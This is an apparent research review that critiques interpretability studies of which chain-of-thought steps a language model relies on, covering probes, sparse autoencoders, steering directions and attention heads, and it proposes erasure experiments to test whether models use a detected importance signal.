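Most steps are removable once the model has its answer, so a probe could do well by detecting commitment. Scalena and colleagues show that this information is available. From the model's forced answers, they sorted the steps into three stages, using a threshold halfway between the model's confidence without reasoning, $p_0$, and its confidence after the full chain, $p_n$:

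$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac12(p_n - p_0)$$

If confidence is at or below τ, the step is a *no-guess*. Above τ, it is a *mid-guess* if the forced answer differs from the model's eventual answer and a *final-guess* if they match. A small probe predicts the stage from the activations at the ends of recent sentences. Scalena and colleagues call the probe linear, but it contains a ReLU, so its success doesn't show that a linear probe could predict the stages.

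The probes were trained on MATH-500 and also tested on a harder maths contest, logic puzzles and science questions. The table shows how often a probe detected the commitment boundary and how often it fired too early.

| Model | Detected, MATH-500 (%) | Too early, MATH-500 (%) | Detected, other sets (%) | Too early, other sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92 | 6 | 69–97 | 3–20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62 | 16 | 98–99 | 0 |
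| Qwen3 14B | 98 | 2 | 78–98 | 0–21 |

The detection rates overstate how well the probe locates the boundary. According to the paper, a detection means the probe fired within two steps of the boundary. But Qwen's median delay on MATH-500 is 19% of the chain, which is more than two steps in any chain longer than about ten sentences, so the rates apparently count any firing after the boundary, however late. The probe fired exactly at the boundary in only 4% to 27% of the MATH-500 chains. The Gemma results are also inconsistent with an appendix, which gives 95% detection and 5% early firing on MATH-500 for what should be the same probe.

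Even so, the activations clearly carry some information about whether the model has an answer, and this information is more than the presence of hedging words. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that open with words such as "wait", "but" or "check", and none of these words was consistently more common on one side of the boundary in all three models.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026), a related paper, used multiple-choice questions. According to Scalena and colleagues' summary, a probe could decode the final answer from a reasoning step's activations before the answer appeared in the reasoning text. A model's activations may therefore encode an answer that its text does not yet show.

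Nikankin and colleagues reduce this problem by labelling only steps in the sufficient prefix, which leaves out most of the checking at the end of a chain. A model can still commit to an answer within the prefix. If it gives the correct answer in three of five samples, it has largely settled on that answer, but a sufficient prefix requires four. A model can also be confident in a wrong answer that it later abandons.

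Removing shortcut steps could also let a probe predict the labels without detecting importance. Suppose a model reaches its answer at step 40 and spends the next 20 steps checking it. Without the lines that contain the answer, the first 40 steps may no longer be sufficient, and the prefix then extends into the checks, so they receive labels too. A probe could classify them as removable because they look like checks on a finished solution.

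### Correctness and progress

Every chain in the Nikankin data ends in a correct answer, so a probe can't separate the two classes by predicting whether the model will succeed. It could still be detecting whether an individual step is correct, since a mistaken step that is corrected later is probably not needed.

Models encode some information about whether their answers are correct. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved school maths problems from GSM8K in numbered steps, and a linear classifier predicted whether the final answer would be right. The classifier achieved an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.87 using the activation just before the answer and the change in activations over the last step, when the model had already finished reasoning. Classifiers that used only the early steps averaged about 0.63, no better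 than one that used the number of steps, which reached 0.65. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) also probes hidden states for information that a model could use to verify its own answers.

The classifier did not transfer well. Its score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500 and to 0.64 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It fell furthest, to 0.60, on GSM8K itself when the prompt no longer required numbered steps. Since the type of problem was the same, much of what the classifier learned seems to depend on the prompt or the format of the solution.

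Sun and colleagues had more success with step numbers. They took the activation at the token before each "Step" marker and trained a separate classifier to recognise each number. The step 1 classifier was almost perfect at every layer. For step 5, accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.77 at the first layer, depending on how the model had been trained, and exceeded 0.90 only after layer 6. The classifiers also worked on MATH-500 (accuracy 0.85 to 1.00) and on solutions to a prompt with no format instructions (0.83 to 0.93). The model still wrote "Step" markers in 64.5% of those solutions, but accuracy was similar on the rest, where the steps were paragraphs, lines, sentences or list items. With shuffled labels, accuracy averaged 0.59.

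Sun and colleagues interpret this as a representation of progress through the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model counts steps. When it has just written "Step 2", the number is available to it, and in solutions without such markers it could count the paragraphs it has completed. The same count can correspond to different stages of reasoning, since step 3 may set up an equation in one solution and state the answer in another. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to compare steps that have the same number but come from solutions of different lengths.

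Phase could still explain some of the importance probe's success. The low correlation between a step's position and the probe's predictions doesn't rule this out, because correlation measures only linear trends. If important steps cluster in the middle of the prefix, after the problem has been restated and before the checking starts, the correlation could be close to zero even though position is informative.

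Jeong and colleagues showed that the type of operation can also be decoded. An importance probe could therefore use several other signals, but their presence doesn't show that it uses any of them.

### Testing the probe with a rival held constant

To find out whether a rival explains the probe's success, researchers can ask how much the activations add once the rival is known. With *r* for the measured rival and the usable information defined earlier, this is

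$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to z\mid r) = H_{\mathcal V}(z\mid r) - H_{\mathcal V}(z\mid r,h)$$

Researchers can train one classifier on the competing features alone and another on those features plus the activations, then compare them on reasoning chains not used to train either. If adding the activations doesn't improve prediction, the competing features account for everything the probe can detect.

If the activations do add something, the result is harder to interpret, because errors in measuring the rival can produce the same outcome. The earlier probe, for example, detects only new numbers and is right 80% of the time. Suppose an automatic counter of new numbers is right for 90% of steps. Among the steps that the counter marks as containing a new number, the probe's area under the ROC curve for importance is still 0.64, well above 0.5. The probe detects nothing about importance beyond novelty,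 but it appears to because it corrects some of the counter's mistakes.

Forced answers and rollouts are noisy too, so this problem would affect most of the rivals in the table. Measuring each rival twice would show how noisy its measurements are. Researchers could then simulate a probe that detects only that rival and see how much of an advantage the probe appears to have.

### Reading the probe's weights as words

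Holding rivals constant can eliminate explanations, but it can't suggest new ones. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a positive description by translating the probe's weights into vocabulary, using a method called the *logit lens*. To choose the next token, a model compares its final activation with a fixed vector $u_t$ for every token *t* in its vocabulary. Leaving out some rescaling, the token's score, or logit, is

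$$\mathrm{score}(t) = u_t^\top h_L$$

The logit lens applies the same comparison to a vector from inside the model. If a direction represented doubt, words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" might get the highest scores. Nikankin and colleagues replaced $h_L$ with the weights a linear probe had learned for each layer, and listed the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

The lists made no sense. The top tokens at layer 19 included "Haarlem", "Hughes" and "Cartoon". Layer 23 is one possible exception in the printed results. Six of its ten highest tokens are three-digit numbers, and four of its ten lowest are the letter *d*, alone or after a bracket or an equals sign. This might be a trace of mathematical content, but the evidence is weak because numbers tend to have similar token vectors, so a direction that happens to favour one will favour others.

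The list could easily look meaningless even if the probe has found a real concept, because a concept like "states a value that the rest of the solution needs" has no single word for it. Early layers may also represent information in a form that the vectors $u_t$, which the model uses only at the end, can't pick up. The test covered the linear probe, which is less accurate than the standard MLP probe in nearly every setting.

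There is a more basic problem with reading weights. A probe's weights show how to *extract* a signal, which can differ from how the signal *appears* in the activations. In the mixed case from the discussion of directions, the activation is (*S* + *N*, *N*), and a step is important when *S* is positive. The best weights are *w* = (1, −1), because subtracting the second value cancels the noise. But the signal itself only affects the first value, so it appears along the direction (1, 0). Now give the model a vocabulary of two tokens:

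| Token | Token vector | Score with the weights (1, −1) | Score with the signal (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "result" | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| "Haarlem" | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The logit lens returns "Haarlem" for the weights and "result" for the signal. For a linear probe fitted by least squares, there is a simple correction, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

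$$c \propto \Sigma w$$

For a yes-or-no label, *c* is also the difference between the average activation of important steps and that of removable steps. Researchers can compute it from the existing data and apply the logit lens to it one layer at a time. Nikankin and colleagues report results only for the weights, which are especially hard to interpret because one probe covers all layers, so the weights at one layer may mostly cancel noise from another.

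### The search for types of important step

Nikankin and colleagues also tried to sort steps by function, based on the idea that different kinds of step should react differently to different interventions. If only a step's content matters, deleting it should do harm but paraphrasing it should not. If its exact wording matters, both should do harm.

The four single-step interventions described earlier gave highly correlated results, so they couldn't separate the steps into types. Most interventions also didn't change the answer, which left little variation to classify. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether types exist.

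The core steps might be a better starting point, since the model needs all of them once the others are removed. Researchers could label them with the eight operations of Jeong and colleagues and calculate what share of the steps in each operation is important. They could then paraphrase one core step while keeping the rest fixed. This should have a clearer effect because the core has so little redundancy.

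### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders provide another way to identify what a probe has found, because people can read the texts where one of their features is active and describe what those texts have in common. If a probe that used only 20 of these features predicted importance nearly as well as the full probe, someone could interpret all 20 this way. The studies so far have looked for features of reasoning in general, and what they could find depended heavily on how they chose the features.

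Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They then chose ten words that the larger DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often in its reasoning than people do in written solutions, and that suggest doubt or reconsideration. A feature scored well if it was active around these words:

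$$\mathrm{score}_i = a_i\,H_i^{0.7} - b_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words, $b_i$ is its share elsewhere, and $H_i$ measures how evenly its activity is spread over those words. A feature with $a_i$ = 2% and $b_i$ = 1% scores 0.01 if it is equally active around all ten words, but −0.01 if it is active around only one.

Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and accepted 46 as signs of uncertainty, exploration or reflection. These interpretations partly reflect how the features were selected, since features active around "perhaps" are likely to look like uncertainty. The method could miss a feature for "computes a quantity that the answer depends on", because that feature might never be active near any of the ten words. To find features that encode importance, researchers would have to select them using labels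 from the removal procedure.

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared a prompt asking for a direct answer with one asking for reasoning, instead of using word lists. They looked for the features whose activity differed most at the first generated token, then kept those that improved answers when artificially increased. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this intervention raised accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% the model achieved when asked to reason.

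The features are reportedly not tied to particular wording or to verbosity. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same intervention lengthened the average answer from 2 tokens to 43, while accuracy stayed at about 28%. Asking for reasoning didn't help on those questions either, so the intervention had a similar effect to the prompt. Still, the description "starts writing out intermediate work" fits both results at least as well as "reasoning" does. A useful control would be text that sounds like reasoning but contains none, such as "Hmm, let me think about this carefully, step by step". A feature that tracks reasoning should stay inactive on it.

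These features were chosen at the first token, so they can't provide much information about how later steps differ. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* (2025) has a design better suited to studying those differences. He and colleagues describe it as starting from the activations of individual steps and discovering behaviours such as reflection and backtracking.

### An autoencoder for whole steps

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, built an autoencoder that works on steps instead of tokens. An encoder reads the earlier text and the step, and compresses them into one vector with few active features. A decoder then has to reproduce the step from this vector and the earlier text. Since the decoder already has the earlier text, the vector only needs to contain what the step adds. Training minimises

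$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid C,\hat h,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) + \lambda\lVert\hat h\rVert_1$$

where *C* is the earlier text, $\hat h$ the vector of features and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the tokens of the step. The first term penalises errors in reproducing the step and the second penalises active features.

This idea is well suited to testing the rival explanation that the probe detects novelty rather than importance. A line that repeats "he still needs 400" should activate almost no features, whereas the first mention should activate more. The amount of activity could therefore measure novelty without depending on exact wording.

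Yang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the features to predict whether a step was correct. On GSM8K, the classifiers reached 78.6% and 80.6% accuracy for the two versions of the autoencoder, compared with 70.5% for always choosing the more common label. On MATH-500, they reached 82.7% and 86.2%, but features from an ordinary token-level autoencoder did slightly better, at 86.9%. Yang and colleagues conclude that language models have some awareness of a step's correctness before they write it, but the experiment can't show this because the encoder takes the finished step as input.

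The features also don't describe the activations of a reasoning model. The encoder and decoder start as copies of a small Qwen or Llama model and are then trained further on existing solutions, so the features capture information that this new network extracts from text. They aren't very sparse, either: on average, 29% of the Qwen version's features (about 260 of 896) are active at once, which is a lot for a person to interpret.

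Yang and colleagues named the features by using a tool to find word patterns that predict when a feature is active, then having a language model label those patterns. On GSM8K, the patterns predicted activity with 79% precision and 80% recall. Such a close match makes a feature easy to name, but it also suggests that the feature is largely a lexical cue. For studying importance, the most interesting features would be those that predict the removal labels but whose activity no word pattern can predict.

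### What a name should predict

Suppose someone proposes that the importance probe detects "steps that derive a new quantity". One requirement is that a classifier built on this description, or on a few readable features that express it, should recover most of the probe's advantage over guessing:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the description} - 50\%}{\text{accuracy of the probe} - 50\%}$$

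If the probe is right 82% of the time and the description 74%, the share is 75%.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons, so a description of what the probe detects should also match its mistakes. The 60 example steps that Nikankin and colleagues print for gpt-oss-20b allow a small version of this test. One simple hypothesis is that the probe detects equations, so the table counts the steps that contain an equals sign.

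| | Probe predicts important | Probe predicts removable |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled important | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Labelled removable | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Equals signs are more common in important steps than in removable ones (20 versus 11), but their frequency hardly differs between the two columns. If the probe detected equations, nearly all of the 15 removable steps it wrongly called important should contain one, but only five do. The hypothesis therefore fails, even though an equals sign predicts the label fairly well. The full labels are public, so anyone can repeat this test with other descriptions on thousands of steps.

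### A constructed pair

Natural chains rarely hold all the rivals constant, so some cases have to be built. The bicycle problem can supply a pair. Keep the problem the same except for its final question, which is one of these:

- In how many weeks will Chandler be able to buy the bicycle?
- What percentage of the price does his birthday money cover?

The model then receives the same chain after either question: "The birthday money is 50 + 35 + 15 = 100. So he still needs 500 − 100 = 400." Only the weeks question requires the 400, which the next line divides by 16. The answer to the percentage question is 100 divided by 500.

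The last step has the same wording in both versions, performs the same operation at the same point in the chain, is equally new and difficult, and is correct both times. A probe that detects any of these properties should give it the same score in both versions, while one that detects importance should score it higher after the weeks question.

Researchers must first confirm that the step is important in one version and removable in the other by forcing the model to answer with and without it. Many models could skip the subtraction with numbers this small, so the actual test would use larger numbers. Researchers must also compare the model's confidence before the step, because it might have already settled on 20% in one version while it is still unsure about the number of weeks in the other. Only pairs with similar confidence at that point would distinguish the step's importance from the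 model's commitment to an answer.

If the scores were equal, "derives a new quantity" would be a better name than "importance", and the probe would score most maths steps correctly only because solutions tend to use the quantities they derive. If the score were higher after the weeks question, the probe would have to be using the connection between the step and the question, but it might still be detecting relevance rather than importance. Scoring a second mention of the 400 would help to tell these apart, because it is as relevant to the weeks question as the first mention but not necessary.

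### Beyond mathematics

A name should also apply to other kinds of problem. "Derives a new quantity" would be of little use in the court cases that JeaniceK and colleagues studied, where the important sentences tended to recall facts. "Supplies information that the answer depends on" would cover both kinds of sentence. A probe trained on maths could be tested on such cases without retraining, using the same removal procedure to produce new importance labels.

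Success there would rule out explanations specific to mathematics, but the probe could still be detecting commitment, meaning whether the model already has an answer. Scalena and colleagues trained probes on maths problems, and those probes still detected most commitment boundaries in logic puzzles and science questions. An importance probe that detects only commitment might therefore transfer just as well, so the new steps would need the same controls as the old ones.

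## Testing whether the model uses the signal

A model might not use the signal that a probe detects. To show that it does, researchers have to change the signal, leave everything else alone and see whether later computation changes.

Take again an activation that stores the label twice, (*y*, *y*), and suppose that later layers read only the first value. A probe on the second value is always right, yet changing that value has no effect on the model. More generally, let *v* be a direction of length 1 and *F* everything the model computes after the step. Setting the projection onto *v* to a new value *c* gives

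$$h' = h + (c - v^\top h)\,v$$

The model uses the signal along *v* if *F*(*h′*) differs from *F*(*h*) for values of *c* that other steps naturally have.

### What deleting a step shows

Nikankin and colleagues delete the text of steps. They do not report adding the importance signal to a step's activations or removing it. If a model fails without the line "500 − 100 = 400", the obvious reason is that it no longer has the number 400. The model could depend entirely on that number and not use any internal signal of the line's importance.

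One of their single-step interventions, which replaces a step's activations with averages from ten other chains, comes close to testing the signal. The replacement should remove whatever part of the signal depends on the original context, and it rarely changed the answer. But it also removes every other contextual detail and keeps any part of the signal that comes from the wording. Since deleting the entire step rarely changed the answer either, the result doesn't show whether the signal matters.

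### A model that encodes the right information and fails

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model seems to ignore information that a probe can decode. Although that information isn't the importance of a step, the case shows how hard it is to establish that a model doesn't use something.

One task from Ye and colleagues gives the model a string of brackets and asks which closing bracket comes next. The reasoning chain counts the open brackets one step at a time, with lines such as "Seen '{', stack depth is 2." For Gemma-2-9B, a linear probe recovered the depth with 82.0% accuracy, but the model answered none of the problems correctly. Ye and colleagues call this the *mapping gap* and conclude that the model encodes the structure of the problem without using it.

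No experiment changed the decoded states, so the claim that the model uses them is a doubtful inference from its wrong answers. The nesting depth doesn't determine the answer, because it is 2 after both "[{" and "{[", but the next closing bracket is "}" in the first case and "]" in the second. A model could therefore use the depth and still choose the wrong bracket. The probe also read the activations at the end of each line, where the chain of thought had just stated the depth, so it may have detected little more than the last number in the text.

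Their own measure of how much steps matter also casts doubt on the conclusion. They put an error in one step, delete everything after it and measure the margin by which the correct answer token beats its strongest competitor. With LD for this margin, rescaled to make models comparable, the *normalised logit difference decay* is

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100$$

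A drop from 4 to 1, for example, gives 75. For Gemma on the bracket task, the average is 12.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.8 to 14.6. The model's preference for the correct bracket therefore depends at least a little on the lines that track the depth. (Even this figure is puzzling, because Ye and colleagues say they compute it only for problems that the model answers correctly, and Gemma answered none.)

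They also report a *reasoning horizon*, the step at which an error does the most harm, typically after 70–85% of the chain. Later errors do little harm, while the overall pattern of similarities between activations stays about the same. Ye and colleagues interpret this as information that the model keeps but no longer uses. But the comparison covers whole activations, so it doesn't identify a particular state that has no effect. On their logic problems, the horizon for two of the three models is the last of 16 steps, so no steps come after it.

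### The TrueThinking direction

Zhao and colleagues did change the activations. They started from their True-Thinking Score (TTS), which measures how strongly the numbers in a step affect an immediate answer, and picked two extreme groups of steps, those with a score of at least 0.9 and those with a score of 0. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the steps in each group and took the difference:

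$$v_\ell = \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \mathrm{TTS}\ge 0.9) - \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \mathrm{TTS}=0)$$

They call this the *TrueThinking direction*. To steer a step, they add $v_\ell$ to the activations of all its tokens at one layer, or subtract it from them, and then prompt the model for the answer.

Zhao and colleagues' two main tests use a step with altered numbers. In the *engagement test*, the model initially answers correctly despite the error. If adding the direction makes the answer wrong, they conclude that the model has started to use the step. In the *disengagement test*, the error has led the model to a wrong answer, and they check whether subtracting the direction restores the correct one.

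The table shows how often each intervention changed the answer, for DeepSeek's reasoning versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and for a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The random vectors have the same length as the TrueThinking direction. All the directions come from AMC, a set of American competition problems, so results on the other two sets show whether the directions transfer.

| Model and problems | Engagement, TrueThinking (%) | Engagement, random (%) | Disengagement, TrueThinking (%) | Disengagement, random (%) |
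|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AMC | 55.0 | 4.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen, MATH | 49.8 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, AIME | 55.5 | 1.5 | 53.6 | 21.4 |
| Llama, AMC | 17.6 | 3.5 | 35.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama, MATH | 14.0 | 5.0 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama, AIME | 38.0 | 2.5 | 47.1 | 29.4 |
| Nemotron, AMC | 35.7 | 4.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Nemotron, MATH | 59.5 | 21.5 | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| Nemotron, AIME | 39.0 | 6.5 | 91.2 | 76.5 |

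Each figure is for the layer where the method worked best, so all of them are somewhat optimistic. In the Qwen model, layers 15 to 22 gave the strongest effects on all three problem sets.

Zhao and colleagues describe the disengagement effects as "far stronger" than those of random vectors. This is true of Qwen, where the difference is 29 to 39 percentage points, but for the other two models it is only 6 to 18 points. Random vectors do well here because the earlier steps already lead to the correct answer, so anything that makes the faulty step harder to read will help.

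The engagement test has a different weakness, because it counts every change from a correct answer to a wrong one, even when the steering simply disrupted the model. Random vectors control for this only in part, since in a space with thousands of dimensions they mostly miss the directions that affect later layers. A stricter test would count only the wrong answers that follow from the inserted error.

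A third result is harder to explain by disruption. It involves cases where the earlier steps contain errors and the model ignores a correct later check and answers wrongly. Adding the direction to the check corrected up to about 51% of these cases.

### Two informative controls

Zhao and colleagues also tried to control attention directly, multiplying the attention to a step by 100 or setting it to 0 at one layer. In the engagement test, this changed 5% to 25% of the answers and beat the TrueThinking direction only for Llama on AMC. In their LessWrong post, they take the weak effect as a sign that attention alone doesn't determine whether a model uses a step. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scaling affected a single layer, while an added vector stays in the residual stream and can change attention in every later layer. Steering along the direction raised attention to the step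 by 193% on average, and steering against it lowered attention by 32.3%.

The other control, the *DropStep direction*, is closer to removability. Zhao and colleagues built it in the same way, but from the steps whose deletion changed the model's confidence most and least. In the engagement test, it changed only 1.5% to 11.0% of the answers, at most seven percentage points more than a random vector did. Nikankin and colleagues also derive their labels from deletion, although they delete many steps at once. A direction built from those labels might therefore steer much less well than the TrueThinking direction.

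### What the TrueThinking direction may represent

The score is the average of two effects, neither of which can exceed 1, so a score of 0.9 requires both to be at least 0.8. Altering a step with that score changes the answer even when all the earlier steps are intact, and the step nearly determines the answer when they are all corrupted. Few steps meet both conditions except those that state the answer or something very close to it. On AIME, only 2.3% of the Qwen model's steps score above 0.7.

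The TrueThinking direction may thus partly represent "this line contains the result", and steering along it may make the model copy the result from the steered line. The result need not be a number. The direction also had an effect on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One altered step there, "train stations are designed to sell both books and periodicals", names one of the wrong options. Nikankin and colleagues delete lines that give away the answer before labeling, so their probe must rely on something else.

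In a further experiment on Nemotron, Zhao and colleagues built steering vectors from groups of steps with different scores. The steering effect grew roughly in line with the score and was negligible for scores below 0.03. This supports a link between the score and the model's use of a step, but part of the trend may come from the length of the vectors. When groups differ less, their averages lie closer together, so the vector between them is shorter and pushes the model less.

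### One direction and a widespread signal

Even if importance is spread over many layers and tokens, one direction at one layer can have such a large effect because Zhao and colleagues add the vector at every token of the step, and the residual stream carries it to every later layer. The intervention therefore reaches as many tokens and layers as the signal does, at least from that layer onwards.

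The vector can also combine several signals. If the two groups of steps differ by $\delta_1$ along direction $e_1$, by $\delta_2$ along $e_2$ and so on, the difference between their averages is

$$v = \delta_1e_1 + \delta_2e_2 + \dots + \delta_ke_k$$

so adding *v* shifts all *k* signals at once.

A steering vector that shifts only one of several signals can still change whether the model uses a step, if the shift is large enough. Suppose later layers add up three signals and use a step when the total is positive. A step with the values −1, −1 and −1 has a total of −3. Adding 4 to the first value raises the total to 1, so the model now uses the step. But for a step with the values 1, 1 and 1, erasing the first signal leaves a total of 2, so the model still uses the step. Steering can therefore show that a direction is able to control the model's behavior, while erasure tests whether that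 behavior depends on the direction.

### How later steps could read the signal

Later tokens receive information from a step only through attention. For a later token *j* and a token *i* in the step, an attention head computes the weight

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j^\top k_i/\sqrt m)}{\sum_r \exp(q_j^\top k_r/\sqrt m)}, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i$$

where $q_j$ is a vector of *m* numbers computed from token *j*, and the matrix $W_K$ belongs to the head. If the activation $h_i$ gains a component *av*, the score inside the exponential changes by $a\,q_j^\top W_K v/\sqrt m$. A head whose vectors $q_j$ point in a similar direction to $W_K v$ would therefore attend more to important steps. The score has to rise by only about 1.1 to triple a small weight, which is close to the average increase under steering.

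Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on a few sentences in their DeepSeek model. For each head, they calculated the average attention $a_i$ that a sentence receives from later sentences at least four positions away. They measured how uneven these averages are by their *kurtosis*:

$$K = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{a_i-\bar a}{s}\right)^4$$

Here $\bar a$ is the mean and *s* the standard deviation. *K* is about 98 if one sentence in 100 receives all the attention, and 1 if half of the sentences receive one amount and the other half receive a different amount.

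*Receiver heads* are attention heads with high kurtosis. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so the concentration of attention is a fairly stable property of the head. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. Randomly selected heads reached 0.45, which means that much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads. Disabling receiver heads reduced the model's accuracy more than disabling random heads did.

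The link to importance is weaker. Sentences that receive more attention from these heads tend to have a larger effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, but the correlation is only 0.22. Receiver heads attend most to plans, doubts and checks, and very little to calculations. But in the examples printed by Nikankin and colleagues, equations were more common among the important steps. If receiver heads respond to a signal of importance, it is probably not the one the removability probe detects. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that a sentence's position affects these results.

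Their attention-suppression experiment tests whether later text depends on a given sentence. They block attention to that sentence in every layer and head, then measure how much the model's token predictions change in each later sentence. The effects correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of 20 chains, but the average correlation was weak (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27).

In the problem about the binary digits of 66666, sentence 12 is a decision to recheck the first answer of 20 digits. Blocking attention to that sentence strongly affects sentence 43, which is about the conflict between that answer and the new answer of 19, and sentence 66, which is about why leading zeros don't count. Particular sentences evidently do affect particular later ones through attention. But blocking a sentence hides its content as well as any signal of its importance, so the experiment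 can't separate their effects.

### Erasing and adding the signal

A direct test would remove the importance signal from a step and leave the content in place. It could work as follows:

1. **Find the subspace.** Hold out whole chains. On the training chains, use LEACE or a rank-limited probe to find the directions that carry importance at each layer. Confirm on the held-out chains that newly trained probes, both linear and MLP, do no better than guessing once these directions are gone.
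2. **Erase it at one step.** Replace the step's projections onto the subspace with their average over all steps, at every token and every layer.
3. **Measure three effects.** Record how much attention later tokens pay to the step, how far later activations move, and how often the model gives the correct answer.
4. **Repeat with other subspaces.** Use random subspaces with the same number of directions, and subspaces for rival concepts such as commitment, novelty and type of operation.
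5. **Steer removable steps upward.** Add the importance direction to steps that the model doesn't need, and see whether it starts to use them.

If the columns of $U_\ell$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace at layer ℓ, and $\mu_\ell$ is the average activation, a simple version of the erasure is

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - U_\ell U_\ell^\top(h_\ell - \mu_\ell)$$

Erasing the signal at a single layer would not be enough, because later layers could compute it again from the rest of the activation.

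The test should use chains cut down to their core steps, since complete chains are too redundant for such a subtle change to affect the answer. Cutting a chain changes the text around the core steps, so researchers would first have to confirm that the probe still classifies those steps as important. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70% on a single chain takes about 60 samples per condition, though pooling many chains would reduce the number needed from each chain.

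Random subspaces used as controls should match the importance subspace in how much deleting them changes the activation, as well as in number of directions. In a model whose activations have 3,584 values, a random direction accounts on average for 1/3,584 of an activation's squared length. The importance direction may account for much more, in which case deleting it would do more damage regardless of what it represents.

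In the bicycle problem, the last stage could involve changing a removable check from "16 times 25 is 400" to "16 times 24 is 400" and adding the importance direction to its tokens. If the answer then changes from 25 to 24, the model has probably taken the number from the steered line, whereas a change to an unrelated number such as 31 more likely means that the steering has disrupted the model.

### What the outcomes would mean

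| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Erasure reduces attention and correct answers much more than the controls do | The model uses the signal |
| Erasure reduces attention, but the answers stay the same | Later layers read the signal, but these answers don't depend on it |
| Erasing a rival has the same effect, and the part of the importance subspace outside the rival's has none | The model uses the rival concept |
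| Random subspaces of the same size do equal harm | The erasure causes general damage |
| Erasure has no effect, but steering does | The direction can influence the model, but the model doesn't need it or has a backup |
| Neither has an effect | The signal is a by-product, or the subspace misses what the model reads |

A lack of effect is hard to interpret because another part of the model may make up for the missing signal, which is called *backup computation*. Suppose two components, A and B, both carry the signal with strength 1, and later layers respond to the stronger one. Erasing either one leaves max(0, 1) = 1, so neither seems to matter. Only erasing both reduces the signal to 0.

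A backup copy of the importance signal could be in the next step. After the model processes "400 divided by 16 is 25", that line's activations may also encode how important the line that produced the 400 was. Researchers could check for copies by erasing the signal at the original step and training a new probe on the steps that follow. If the probe still predicts the original step's importance, they should erase the signal in those later steps too, and extend the random controls to the same steps. If the model gives fewer correct answers only when both copies are erased, that would reveal a backup. If the new probe finds no copy and the answers still don't change, the model probably reaches them without using the signal.
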